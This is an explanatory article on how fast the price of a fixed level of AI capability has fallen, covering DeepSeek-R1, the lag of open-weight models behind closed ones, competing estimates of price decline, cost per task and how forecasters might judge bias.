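# The falling price of fixed AI capability, DeepSeek-R1, and forecasts of how fast AI capability spreads

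## What the price of a fixed capability and the open-weight lag are

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT from the American company OpenAI, are programs that produce text and computer code in response to written instructions. The best models are expensive to develop and, when new, expensive to use. Once a model has reached a given level of performance, the price of that level usually falls fast, and other developers usually reach it too, including some who let anyone download their models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a downloadable model that came close to OpenAI's o1 at a small fraction of the price. The release surprised investors, commentators and at least some AI forecasters.

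### Tokens, list prices and scores

Developers who build on a language model pay by the token, a unit of text that is usually a short word or part of one. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) explains that they pay for both the text they send to the model and the text it returns. Providers therefore publish two list prices per million tokens, one for input and a higher one for output. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, at $8 for input and $40 for output. At those prices, sending a 10,000-token document costs 8 cents, and getting back a 2,000-token summary costs another 8 cents.

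The cost of a task is harder to calculate for reasoning models, because developers train them to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and the buyer normally pays for those steps as output. If the summary above took 20,000 tokens of intermediate steps, the bill would rise from 16 cents to 96 cents with no change in the list price. Many of these models also have an effort setting that controls how much reasoning they do.

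To talk about the price of a *capability*, you need a way to tell whether two models are equally good, such as a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and the score is often the percentage a model gets right. FrontierCode 2.0, for example, consists of 132 programming tasks in real open-source projects, and a model passes a task if the project's maintainers would accept its change. Other benchmarks average many tests into one number. The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and compares their prices, combines nine benchmarks and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category.

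The price of a fixed capability is then the lowest price at which some model reaches a stated score on a stated benchmark, followed over time. Take a score of 57 on the Intelligence Index. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, reaches it at list prices of $10 and $50. About two and a half months later GPT-6.2 Sol, a smaller sibling of the newer Astra, reached the same score at $2 and $10. That is a fifth of the price for the same measured performance. (It is also one pair of models, and nobody should read a yearly rate off it.)

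A model with cheaper tokens can still cost more per task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 lists at $4 and $20 in ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly table of rankings, which makes it much cheaper per token than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But Artificial Analysis (2026), in announcing version 5 of its index that October, found that at maximum effort Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task, against $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra, and scored one point higher. At low effort, Opus 5.5 cost only $0.98 per task, but its score dropped from 58 to 35.

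Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a well-known science test, from its index because the leading models had nearly saturated it, and gave more weight to tests with hidden questions, which developers cannot train on. Each such revision changes the scores, so a record that runs over several years has to either stay with one test until it stops being informative or link several tests together, which takes some judgement.

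### Closed and open-weight models

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until its output is good. Anyone with the file of weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps that file, and everyone else sends requests to the developer or to a host it has licensed. Several companies may sell access to a closed model without competing much on price. ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) shows that OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft all charge $8 and $40 for the standard service. Versions tied to a particular region cost 10% more.

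The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights. An open-weight release can include less than an open-source one, because the developer may well keep the training data and code private. Most developers use Hugging Face, which *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) describes as a platform for sharing models, datasets and applications. In one recent case, the Beijing company Moonshot AI first sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and programming interface in October 2026. It put the weights on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

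A model that anyone can download may still be too large to run at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* the file takes up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 after heavy compression, which is still far too large for a single machine with consumer graphics cards. Publishing a model of that size matters most to hosting companies, because any firm with the hardware can sell access to it without having paid to develop it. Customers can get the same model from another host, so a host that charges much more than its running costs is likely to lose them. The original developer faces the same competition if it also sells access.

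How freely companies can compete to offer an open-weight model as a service depends on its licence. Moonshot requires a separate agreement from any company that sells Kimi K3.1 Pro to others as a service and bills more than $20 million a year, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that requires little more than keeping the copyright notice.

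### From GPT-4 to late 2026

A frontier model is one at or near the best measured performance on a given date. The label expires quickly, as a few dates make clear:

- March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4, a closed model, which for about a year was the standard that rivals tried to meet.
- September 2024: OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1 and the first reasoning model to go on general sale.
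- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight reasoning model. A week later the shares of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training and running such models, fell 17% in a day.
- Early November 2026: Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It had scored 46 on the Intelligence Index the week before, the best result of any open-weight model.
- 9 to 17 November 2026: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, all of them closed, on dates that TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists. They scored 65, 60 and 62.

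Yasir Atalan described the conventional wisdom before Nvidia's shares fell in *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, an essay for CSIS, a Washington research institute. The United States was thought to have a decisive lead in the best language models, partly because its companies could afford enormous amounts of computing power. American export controls were supposed to keep the most advanced chips out of Chinese hands. A strong and cheap Chinese model put that reasoning in doubt, and investors worried that developers would need fewer chips than expected. Atalan instead expected cheaper AI to raise demand for chips.

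Which model leads depends on the test. Fable 5.2 was first on the Intelligence Index in November 2026. On Arena, a site where people vote between answers without knowing which model wrote them, ITHome listed Gemini 4 Carbon first and Fable 5.2 eighth in the last full week of that month, though the scores were close. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own new benchmark of professional work. A claim that a model has "caught up with the frontier" is therefore incomplete without the name of a test.

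### How cheap, how soon, and how widely used

The open-weight lag is the time between the first closed model to reach a level of performance and the first open-weight model to reach it. If a closed model gets to some score in January and an open-weight model gets there in May, the lag at that score is four months. One can measure a Chinese lag in the same way. The lag is easily confused with the difference in scores on a given day. In the week when Moonshot published its weights, PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed again. Artificial Analysis had just reported that the gap had widened from 3 points to 12 with the move to the harder version 5 of its index. Neither report gives a lag, but *Open-weight models*, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates it at months rather than years.

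The price of a fixed capability determines who can afford to use it, and how much. The open-weight lag concerns who can build it, and so how long its first developer can decide who gets access and on what terms. In October 2026, for instance, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A company that finds its closed model doing this can block the requests, but nobody can recall open weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

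The price of a fixed capability and the open-weight lag can also move separately. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price, but the same company made both, so no new developer had gained the capability. Moonshot charges $2 and $10 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same list prices as GPT-6.2 Sol, which scores 11 points higher. An open-weight release can therefore let more people run a good model without setting a new low price for that level of performance. R1 drew so much attention partly because it seemed to do both.

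Capability diffusion covers both of these, the spread of a capability to more developers and to cheaper products. It does not cover adoption, which is how many firms and households use AI and for what. Adoption can be slow even when diffusion is fast. For example, a hospital or an insurer that wants to use a language model has to rearrange work, settle who may see which data and decide who answers for mistakes, and cheaper tokens do little to speed up these steps.

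There is also no one obvious way to count use. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests on to many models. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026), relaying a CNBC report, gives OpenRouter's figures for paid use between early January and mid-November 2026. The number of tokens rose 44-fold, spending rose 7.6-fold and the average price per token fell by 83%. This average doesn't track the price of a fixed capability, because it also falls when customers switch to weaker and cheaper models. In a two-week period late in the year, Chinese laboratories accounted for 75% of the tokens on OpenRouter and American ones for 17%. But American models had 81% of app downloads in the third quarter, according to a Lowy Institute analysis, so developers who shop around on price are evidently not typical of other users.

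### What it would mean for forecasters to lean one way

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus are websites where people assign probabilities to future events. The person who writes a question must choose something checkable, such as whether an open-weight model will reach a certain score by a certain date, and state in advance what evidence will settle it. Participants enter their probabilities and revise them as news comes in. The platform combines these into a crowd forecast, for example by taking the median or by giving more weight to people whose past forecasts were accurate.

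You can learn very little about forecasters from one outcome. If they give an event a 10% chance and it happens, they may have been wrong, or this may have been the one time in ten. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and checking that takes many settled questions.

Forecasters can be wrong without being biased. Suppose they predict on four occasions that a price will fall tenfold, and it actually falls 3-fold, 5-fold, 20-fold and 35-fold. Their forecasts are inaccurate, but they miss in both directions. If the price instead falls 20-fold, 25-fold, 30-fold and 40-fold, the forecasters are biased, because they underpredict every time. If that pattern holds, you could improve their next forecast by raising it, without knowing anything about AI.

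Bias in AI forecasts is also hard to judge because many questions depend on the same event. Suppose a crowd gives a 30% chance to each of ten questions about how soon cheap or open models will catch up, and all ten come out "yes". If the questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would see this about six times in a million, so the case for bias would be overwhelming. But if a single release settled all ten, they amount to one question, and it is unsurprising that a 30% event happened. Real sets of questions fall somewhere in between, and it is often hard to say where. Selective memory adds to the difficulty, since people still talk about R1 but hardly anyone recalls a question that closed because the predicted model never appeared.

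The surprise of 2025 could have been one missed event or the result of a standing bias. If it was one event, forecasts on questions that had little to do with R1 should have been too fast about as often as too slow. If forecasters habitually expect capabilities to spread more slowly than they do, their forecasts should also have been too slow on questions that closed before January 2025, and on questions they answered afterwards, when R1 was fresh in their minds.

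## How fast token prices fell for a fixed level of performance

Estimates of how fast token prices fall range from less than 2-fold to 900-fold a year. Researchers mostly agree about the prices themselves, but they hold different things fixed and cover different months. You can't tell whether forecasters expected too slow a fall until you know which estimate to compare their forecasts with.

### Epoch AI's method

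In 2025, Epoch AI's researchers published the study that most later work responds to. They used six benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), MATH-500 and the harder MATH level 5 (mathematics), HumanEval (coding), and the vote-based Arena rating. On each benchmark, their thresholds were scores that beat those of every earlier model, such as GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond.

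For each threshold, the comparison includes a model only if it reached the threshold and cost less than every earlier model that had reached it. Each model's price is an average of its two list prices, with input given three times the weight of output. GPT-4 listed at $30 for input and $60 for output, so its price is (3 × 30 + 60) / 4, or $37.50. The comparison excludes reasoning models because they use so many more tokens that their price per token is misleading.

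Six models survive this procedure at GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond:

| Release | Model | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | $37.50 | 33% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | $15.00 | 50% |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large (Mistral) | $6.00 | 36% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | $0.50 | 33% |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | $0.13 | 39% |
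| December 2024 | Phi 4 (Microsoft) | $0.12 | 53% |

The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the price. On a logarithmic scale, a fall from $100 to $10 is as large as a fall from $10 to $1, so a price that drops by the same factor every year traces a straight line, and the slope gives the factor. The fitted line drops from about $53 to 8 cents in 21 months, a 40-fold fall per year. Using only the first and last actual prices would give a 27-fold fall per year. The fitted line is steeper mainly because the price fell from $6 to 13 cents over about eleven weeks in early 2024.

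Epoch AI's researchers repeated this for every threshold with at least four prices and found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The slowest fall was for GPT-3.5 Turbo's level on MMLU. The fastest was for GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond, where the price fell 63-fold in seven months, from $7.50 in May 2024 to 12 cents that December. The 900-fold figure comes from extending the fitted line to twelve months, and nobody has observed a fall that large within a year.

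The fastest price declines all started after January 2024. When the researchers dropped the earlier data, the median rate of decline rose from 50 to 200, even though some of the thresholds dated from before 2024. Prices had apparently started to fall faster at most levels of performance. The researchers doubted that the fastest declines would last, since they had seen them for only about a year. The prices in their table run from November 2021 to February 2025.

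### From $20 to 7 cents

The figure most people quote comes from *Research and Development* (2025), a chapter of the annual AI Index report by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. The price of a model that scores 64.8 on MMLU, GPT-3.5's score, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Journalists still repeat this figure, for instance in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. But the score, both prices and the cheaper model (Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B) match a series in Epoch AI's table, so these sources together are one piece of evidence.

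If a price falls from P₀ to P₁ in m months, the yearly factor is

F = (P₀ / P₁)^(12 / m)

The price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell by a factor of 20 / 0.07, or about 286, in 23 months (m = 23), so F = 286^(12/23), or about 19-fold a year. The price halved every 2.8 months (23 × ln 2 / ln 286). The AI Index gives the duration as "approximately 18 months", but its own dates are 23 months apart. If the fall had taken 18 months, the yearly factor would be 43.

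The choice of starting month matters even more. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo at $2 in March 2023, so the first tenfold drop took little more than three months. Measured from that month, the price fell from $2 to 7 cents in 19 months, or about 8-fold a year. The 19-fold rate is also correct, but it includes the first tenfold drop.

An estimate close to the lower figure was public two months before R1. In *Welcome to LLMflation*, an article for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Appenzeller (2024) tracked the price of the cheapest model above each of two MMLU scores. For a score of 42, the price fell 1,000-fold in three years, from $60 in November 2021 to 6 cents, or 10-fold a year. For a score of 83, it fell 62-fold from March 2023, or about 12-fold a year. The firm invests in AI companies and so has reasons to like such a trend, but the prices are easy to check and Appenzeller's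 rate is lower than most of Epoch AI's. By the end of 2024, a forecaster could therefore have used 10-fold a year as a simple rule.

### GPT-4's level in list prices

OpenAI's own prices fell much more slowly than the price of the cheapest equivalent model. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) lists the input prices: $30 for GPT-4 in March 2023, $10 for GPT-4 Turbo that November, $5 for GPT-4o in May 2024 and $2 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. The price fell 15-fold in 25 months, or a little under 4-fold a year. The later models were also better than GPT-4.

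GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. In February 2025, Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Du judges better than GPT-4 on most benchmarks, at 10 cents for input. Its averaged price in Epoch AI's table implies about 40 cents for output. Input had become 300 times cheaper and output 150 times cheaper in just under two years. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) reports only about a 40-fold fall in the output price over roughly the same period, from $60 to under $1.50. The difference probably comes from which model counts as GPT-4's equal.

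For early 2026, Du still gives 10 cents per million tokens as the price of at least GPT-4's quality, again with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the example. If that was the lowest price then, it had not changed for a year, and the average fall since March 2023 had slowed to about 7-fold a year. But Du was not looking for the cheapest model above a fixed score, so a cheaper one may well have existed. There was also little left to save, since having a model read a whole novel at that price costs between one and two cents.

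### Why cheap models got cheaper more slowly

Du's main result looks incompatible with all this. He sorted 60 list prices into three market tiers and fitted a curve to the input prices in each. In the economy tier, which is meant to hold models below $0.50, the fitted price is

P(t) = 1.96 × e^(−0.629 t)

with t in years. The half-life is ln 2 / 0.629, or 1.10 years, so prices fell less than 2-fold a year. The half-life of the middle tier is 1.55 years. For flagship models the curve hardly fits at all.

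Both results can be true because the models in a tier keep improving. Similarly, the cheapest laptop in a shop costs about what it did some years ago but is much better, and a new laptop as slow as the old one would cost very little. In Epoch AI's table, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash cost 13 cents and scored 39% on GPQA Diamond, while its successor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, cost 18 cents and scored 62%. The price of Google's cheap model had therefore gone up, but the price of a score above 60% had fallen 12-fold. Five months earlier, the cheapest model in the table with such a score had been Gemini 1.5 Pro, at $2.19.

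In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute combined 21,024 list prices with a capability score for each model, estimated from 64 benchmarks. From January 2025 to July 2026, models already on sale became only about 7% cheaper per year, and the average list price across models on sale rose slightly. By regressing price on capability, Zhu estimated that the price of a fixed level of capability fell by about 40% a year. All of that fall came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices.

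So the half-life of 1.10 years doesn't contradict the far larger price declines for fixed performance. The estimate is also weak, because Du had only 23 economy-tier prices and the curve explains 19% of their variation. The curve starts at $1.96, which is odd for a tier with a ceiling of $0.50. The ceiling also excludes models until their prices fall below it, so the tier misses much of any decline.

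Anyone who predicted the price of GPT-4-level performance from what cheap models usually cost would have expected it to fall 2-fold or 3-fold per year, which was much too cautious. The forecasts of GPT-4's API price give some evidence on whether forecasters actually reasoned this way.

### How much depends on the test and the threshold

The fitted prices in Epoch AI's table imply that the price of matching GPT-4 fell by about 16-fold a year on MMLU, 36-fold on HumanEval, 40-fold on GPQA Diamond and 77-fold by Arena rating. The highest rate is almost five times the lowest, though all four describe what people loosely call GPT-4-level performance. GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond is also a low bar, since blind guessing among the four options scores 25%.

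Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, sorted models into bands by their GPQA Diamond score and found a similar spread. The price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Part of the difference is probably due to how long each level of performance has been available. A level of performance is expensive when only one company offers it, so the price can fall a lot in the first year or so. After that, the model may already cost a few cents, and further savings are small. Forecasters should therefore expect the price of a new capability to fall faster than the price of one that has been around for three years.

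Gundlach and colleagues estimate an overall rate of 5-fold to 10-fold a year, much lower than Epoch AI's median. They give three reasons for the difference. They priced whole benchmark runs, so a model that uses more tokens counts as more expensive. Their data cover April 2024 to November 2025 and so miss the early drops. They also had almost ten times as many models per benchmark as Epoch AI. Epoch AI's researchers had partly checked the first point and found that the cost of running a benchmark fell about as fast as the price per token. In the one of six cases where the two differed most, the cost of running the benchmark fell 200-fold a year and the price per token fell 400-fold. But they had left out reasoning models, for which the number of tokens matters most.

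A cheap model can also match an expensive one on a benchmark without being as good overall. Developers sometimes train on benchmark questions by accident, or choose training data with the benchmark in mind, which Epoch AI's researchers thought had become more common since 2024. Microsoft's Phi 4, a small model priced at 12 cents, matches GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond and beats it on mathematics. But it isn't among the models that match even the older GPT-4 Turbo by Arena rating, so people who compared answers evidently liked it less than its test scores would suggest. Phi 4 sets the final price in the 900-fold series. By Arena rating, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the last model, the price of GPT-4o's level of performance fell about 180-fold a year, which is still very fast but only a fifth of the 900-fold figure.

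Zhu checked how much such problems could distort his own index. Ten benchmarks link older and newer models on his capability scale, and six of the nine he could test showed patterns consistent with leaked questions. When he removed those six, the models' ranking barely changed, but the estimated yearly fall in price shrank from about 40% to 29%, and the margin of error now included no fall. A price index also depends on how much better one model is than another, which leaked questions make harder to measure.

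List prices can overstate what buyers pay, because large customers negotiate discounts and many providers charge less for repeated text or for work that can wait. If those discounts have grown, the prices buyers actually pay have fallen faster than list prices. Some of the fall may also be temporary. *AI Token Futures Market* describes a buyers' market in which providers with spare capacity sell below marginal cost to win customers, much as electricity companies did after liberalisation. Outsiders can't easily check whether prices are below cost, because companies rarely publish what it costs them to run a model. A large, lasting subsidy seems less likely for open-weight models, since many independent hosts would all have to keep losing money on the same product.

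### Where the savings came from

Better chips explain only a small part of the fall in token prices. Stanford HAI estimates that the cost of AI hardware fell 30% a year for the same performance. That is a factor of about 2 over the 23 months in which GPT-3.5-level performance became 286 times cheaper. The remaining factor of more than 140 has to come from the models, the software that runs them and the sellers' margins.

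The largest technical saving is in the size of the model. To produce a token, a computer has to fetch the model's active parameters from memory and calculate with each of them, so a model with a tenth as many active parameters costs very roughly a tenth as much to run. Developers have reduced that number in several ways:

- They train small models on far more text than researchers once thought worthwhile. Appenzeller notes that by late 2024 a model with 1 billion parameters could beat a 175-billion-parameter model from three years before.
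- They train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which is called distillation.
- They divide a model into many parts, or experts, and use only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time.

Some of the fall in token prices comes from shifting costs from the user to the developer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that a developer can cut the computation needed to run a model tenfold by using ten to a hundred times as much computation to train it. This is worthwhile for a model with millions of users, but it means that falling token prices can overstate how much the total cost of creating and running a capability has fallen.

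Engineers have also made it cheaper to run a model of a given size. They store each parameter in fewer bits. Appenzeller expected a move from 16 bits to 4, which should cut the cost by at least a factor of four. They also process many customers' requests together and reuse earlier calculations.

In an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues used open-weight models to estimate how much of the rest of the decline came from competition. Since the hosts of an open-weight model compete on price, a fall in its lowest price should mostly reflect efficiency gains. They found that prices for open-weight models fell 7-fold to 28-fold a year at a fixed band of scores, but only 3-fold to 4-fold when they used a regression on all the models in the middle range. They concluded that the 100-fold and 1,000-fold declines in the wider market probably came mostly from competition.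 The distinction matters for future prices because a seller can cut an inflated margin only once, while engineers can keep making models more efficient.

*The Price of Progress* removes the fall in hardware prices from the open-weight trend and attributes the remaining decline, about 3-fold a year, to better models and software. That rate is similar to common estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient. The paper estimates that these improvements were the largest cause of the price decline in 2024 and 2025, ahead of hardware and competition. The 3-fold figure is rough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives it as 3.2-fold, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. The method also assumes that closed models became more efficient at the same pace as open ones, which nobody outside the companies can verify.

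Du instead attributes none of the price decline to hardware and slightly more than 100% to technical progress. But he calculates technical progress as whatever his measured inputs don't explain, so it includes changes in profit margins and any errors in the data. He also finds a break in the trend in May 2024, after which he thinks competition drove prices. DeepSeek had just offered its V2 model at 14 cents for input, and OpenAI followed in July with GPT-4o mini at 15 cents. This explanation is plausible and fits the sudden drop in Epoch AI's series that spring. The statistical evidence for the break is weaker than it looks, because Du tested every possible date and reported the strongest result, which makes a significant result much easier to find.

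Epoch AI's researchers looked for clear evidence that shrinking profit margins had caused the fall in prices, but found none. How much of the fall came from competition is therefore quite uncertain, and probably differs by level of performance. Competition's share should be largest where only one company offered a level of performance until rivals matched it, as happened to OpenAI with GPT-4 in 2024.

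### Prices in 2025 and 2026

The decline seems to have slowed after Epoch AI's data end. In Zhu's data, the closest later comparison, the lowest price of a model above the median capability of January 2025 fell only about 1.6-fold a year up to July 2026. For models that would have ranked in the top quarter in January 2025, it fell about 2.3-fold a year. Part of the gap comes from the method, because Zhu uses different capability thresholds and includes reasoning models. But method alone probably doesn't explain the difference between 50-fold or 200-fold a year and about 2-fold, so Epoch AI's doubt about the fastest declines looks justified.

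The fall was also uneven. In Zhu's index for the whole market, half of the decline over those 18 months came in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini entered his data, and September 2025, when small versions of GPT-5 did. R1 alone accounts for about a third of the February drop, or roughly 5% off the market-wide price of a given capability. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

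A forecaster who expected prices to keep falling 10-fold a year would therefore have been far too optimistic about the first half of 2026, at least by this measure. Because prices depend so much on a few releases, a six-month forecast can be badly wrong in either direction even if the forecaster has the long-run rate about right.

Companies started cutting prices at the frontier in the second half of 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra has a list price a fifth lower than that of its weaker predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and PYMNTS reported in 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen token prices within six weeks. The price fell fivefold from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Sol in about two and a half months. The formula above would convert that to a fall of more than 2,000-fold a year, which is a good reason not to use the formula on such short periods.

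The best models, though, have not become much cheaper per token over several years. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $16 per million tokens, assuming three input tokens for every output token. That is less than half of GPT-4's $37.50 in March 2023, but more than twice GPT-4o's $7.50 in May 2024.

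## What a completed task costs

A customer's bill depends on how many tokens a task takes as well as on the price of each token, and newer models often use many more tokens. Suppose an older model costs $10 per million output tokens and answers a question in 2,000 tokens, for 2 cents. A newer reasoning model costs $1 per million but uses 40,000 tokens, so its answer costs 4 cents. The bill has doubled even though the price per token fell tenfold. The newer model may still be a good deal, since the older one may have got the question wrong.

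An agent, which is a language model that works in a loop, adds tokens in a different way. It takes a step, such as opening a file or running a test, reads the result and chooses the next step. At each step, the software normally resends the whole history to the model. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, a 50-step job sends 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 50,000 tokens, or about 1.3 million in total, although the final history is only 50,000 tokens long.

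Providers charge much less for this repeated text because they can store the earlier calculations. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the bill for an agent on coding tasks at the list prices of Moonshot's Kimi K3. At low effort, repeated input made up 90% of the tokens but only 27% of the cost, while output made up less than 4% of the tokens but 54% of the cost. The agent read about 27 tokens for every one it wrote, so the usual average of list prices, which assumes three input tokens for every output token, is a poor fit for this kind of work.

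Paying for more reasoning doesn't always help, either. On four of the five tasks in that experiment, the agent nearly always succeeded at any effort setting, with one exception. On one of those four, the agent got only the original bug report, and it succeeded 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort.

### Pricing whole benchmark runs

To measure what a given level of performance costs, you can multiply the tokens a model used on a benchmark by their prices. Gundlach and colleagues did this with Epoch AI's records of benchmark runs and archived price pages from Artificial Analysis, always using the cheapest provider's prices. They covered GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME (an American mathematics competition) and SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software. They had 93 models for GPQA Diamond but only 19 for SWE-bench Verified.

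They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

log(cost of the run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a percentage point is harder to gain. β₁ measures how much more a better score costs at a given time, and β₂ measures how fast the cost of a given score changes. In their main analysis, the researchers dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, since a price-conscious buyer would have had no reason to choose it.

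| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost at a given score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

The summary "5-fold to 10-fold" rounds these estimates. A factor below 1 means the price rose, so the interval for SWE-bench Verified includes the possibility that fixing bugs got no cheaper. This is unfortunate because this benchmark is the closest of the three to paid work.

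The researchers used open-weight models to estimate that better models and software cut costs about 3-fold a year. Costs for open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on the mock AIME. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 1 / 0.7, or 1.43, and dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves 3.2. The researchers attribute any faster fall among closed models to competition. This extra fall was small on GPQA Diamond, where costs for all models together fell 5.3-fold a year, but large on the mock AIME, where they fell 11.7-fold.

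The 3-fold gain depends heavily on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model instead of only the best-value ones, the fall on GPQA Diamond was only 1.2-fold a year, less than better hardware alone should have produced. They suspect many developers had other priorities, such as speed or abilities the benchmark doesn't test. That is plausible, but it means the 3-fold figure describes the most efficient models, not typical ones.

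### Estimates from 3-fold to 64-fold

A cost per attempt ignores how often the attempt fails. In 2025, Erol, El and colleagues proposed a measure that includes failures, the cost-of-pass:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / probability that it succeeds

A model that costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds one time in five has a cost-of-pass of 50 cents. A model that costs 30 cents per attempt and succeeds nine times in ten has a cost-of-pass of 33 cents, so it is cheaper despite its higher price per attempt. The formula assumes that the buyer can recognise a correct answer and try again after a wrong one, which is realistic for code that comes with tests but much less so for legal advice.

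Gundlach and colleagues cite figures from Erol and colleagues showing that the cost-of-pass fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 but 3.2-fold on AIME 2024, a harder mathematics test.

Costs fell even faster on WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning problems in which a model writes code and improves it over five rounds. Between mid-2023 and August 2025, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months, or fell about 64-fold a year. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost about 60 cents per task. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released 18 months later, matched its score for 0.14 cents, about 430 times less.

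The estimated halving time ranges from 1.7 to 2.4 months, or a 146-fold to 33-fold fall in cost per year, depending on how the line is fitted to the same points. On Aider Polyglot, another coding benchmark, the range is 1.0 to 2.4 months, based on little more than a year of data. The WeirdML costs also come from runs in the summer of 2025, at that summer's prices, even for models released much earlier. Hosts may have charged more for the open-weight models at first, in which case some of the savings are dated too early.

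A larger study supports a rate between these. In *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, this time counting reasoning tokens. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, that cost has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of answering a GPQA Diamond question at about 81% accuracy fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months.

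Emberson and Roodman's most useful result for reconciling the estimates is that costs fall more slowly as a capability ages. The cost of reaching a given score fell by an average of 66% a quarter just after a model first reached it, and by 32% a quarter two years later. Over a year, those rates would amount to falls of 75-fold and a little under 5-fold, so age alone could explain both the 64-fold fall on WeirdML and the 5-fold fall on GPQA Diamond. However, the slowdown was clear on only three of the five benchmarks, and Emberson and Roodman didn't test why it happens. They also assume that a buyer switches to the cheapest adequate model every time one appears, which few real customers do.

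### An index whose direction depends on the window

The cheapest adequate model is one product at the edge of the market. The index that Zhu built covers the market as a whole. It comes from fitting list prices to his capability scores with the equation

log(price) = α + β × capability + δ(month)

Here β is the extra price of a more capable model, and δ is a separate term for each month. If δ falls from one month to the next, the same capability has become cheaper. Because β changed over time, Zhu refitted the equation on a moving 13-month window, kept only the change in δ between the last two months of each window, and joined those changes into a series.

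For the cost per task, he replaced the price per token with the price multiplied by the number of output tokens that the model needs for a fixed set of tests. The results point in different directions:

| Method | Months covered | Yearly change | 95% interval (log change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One equation for all months | April 2025 to July 2026 | +36% | −0.61 to +1.45 |
| 7-month window | September 2025 to July 2026 | +120% | −0.16 to +1.75 |
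| 13-month window | March to July 2026 | −38% | −1.45 to +0.62 |

The sign flips partly because the windows cover different months. The data on cost per task begin in April 2025, and a window gives no monthly changes until it is full, so the 7-month window gives ten and the 13-month window only four. The yearly fall of 38% is extrapolated from March to July 2026, and a few releases in those months could have produced it.

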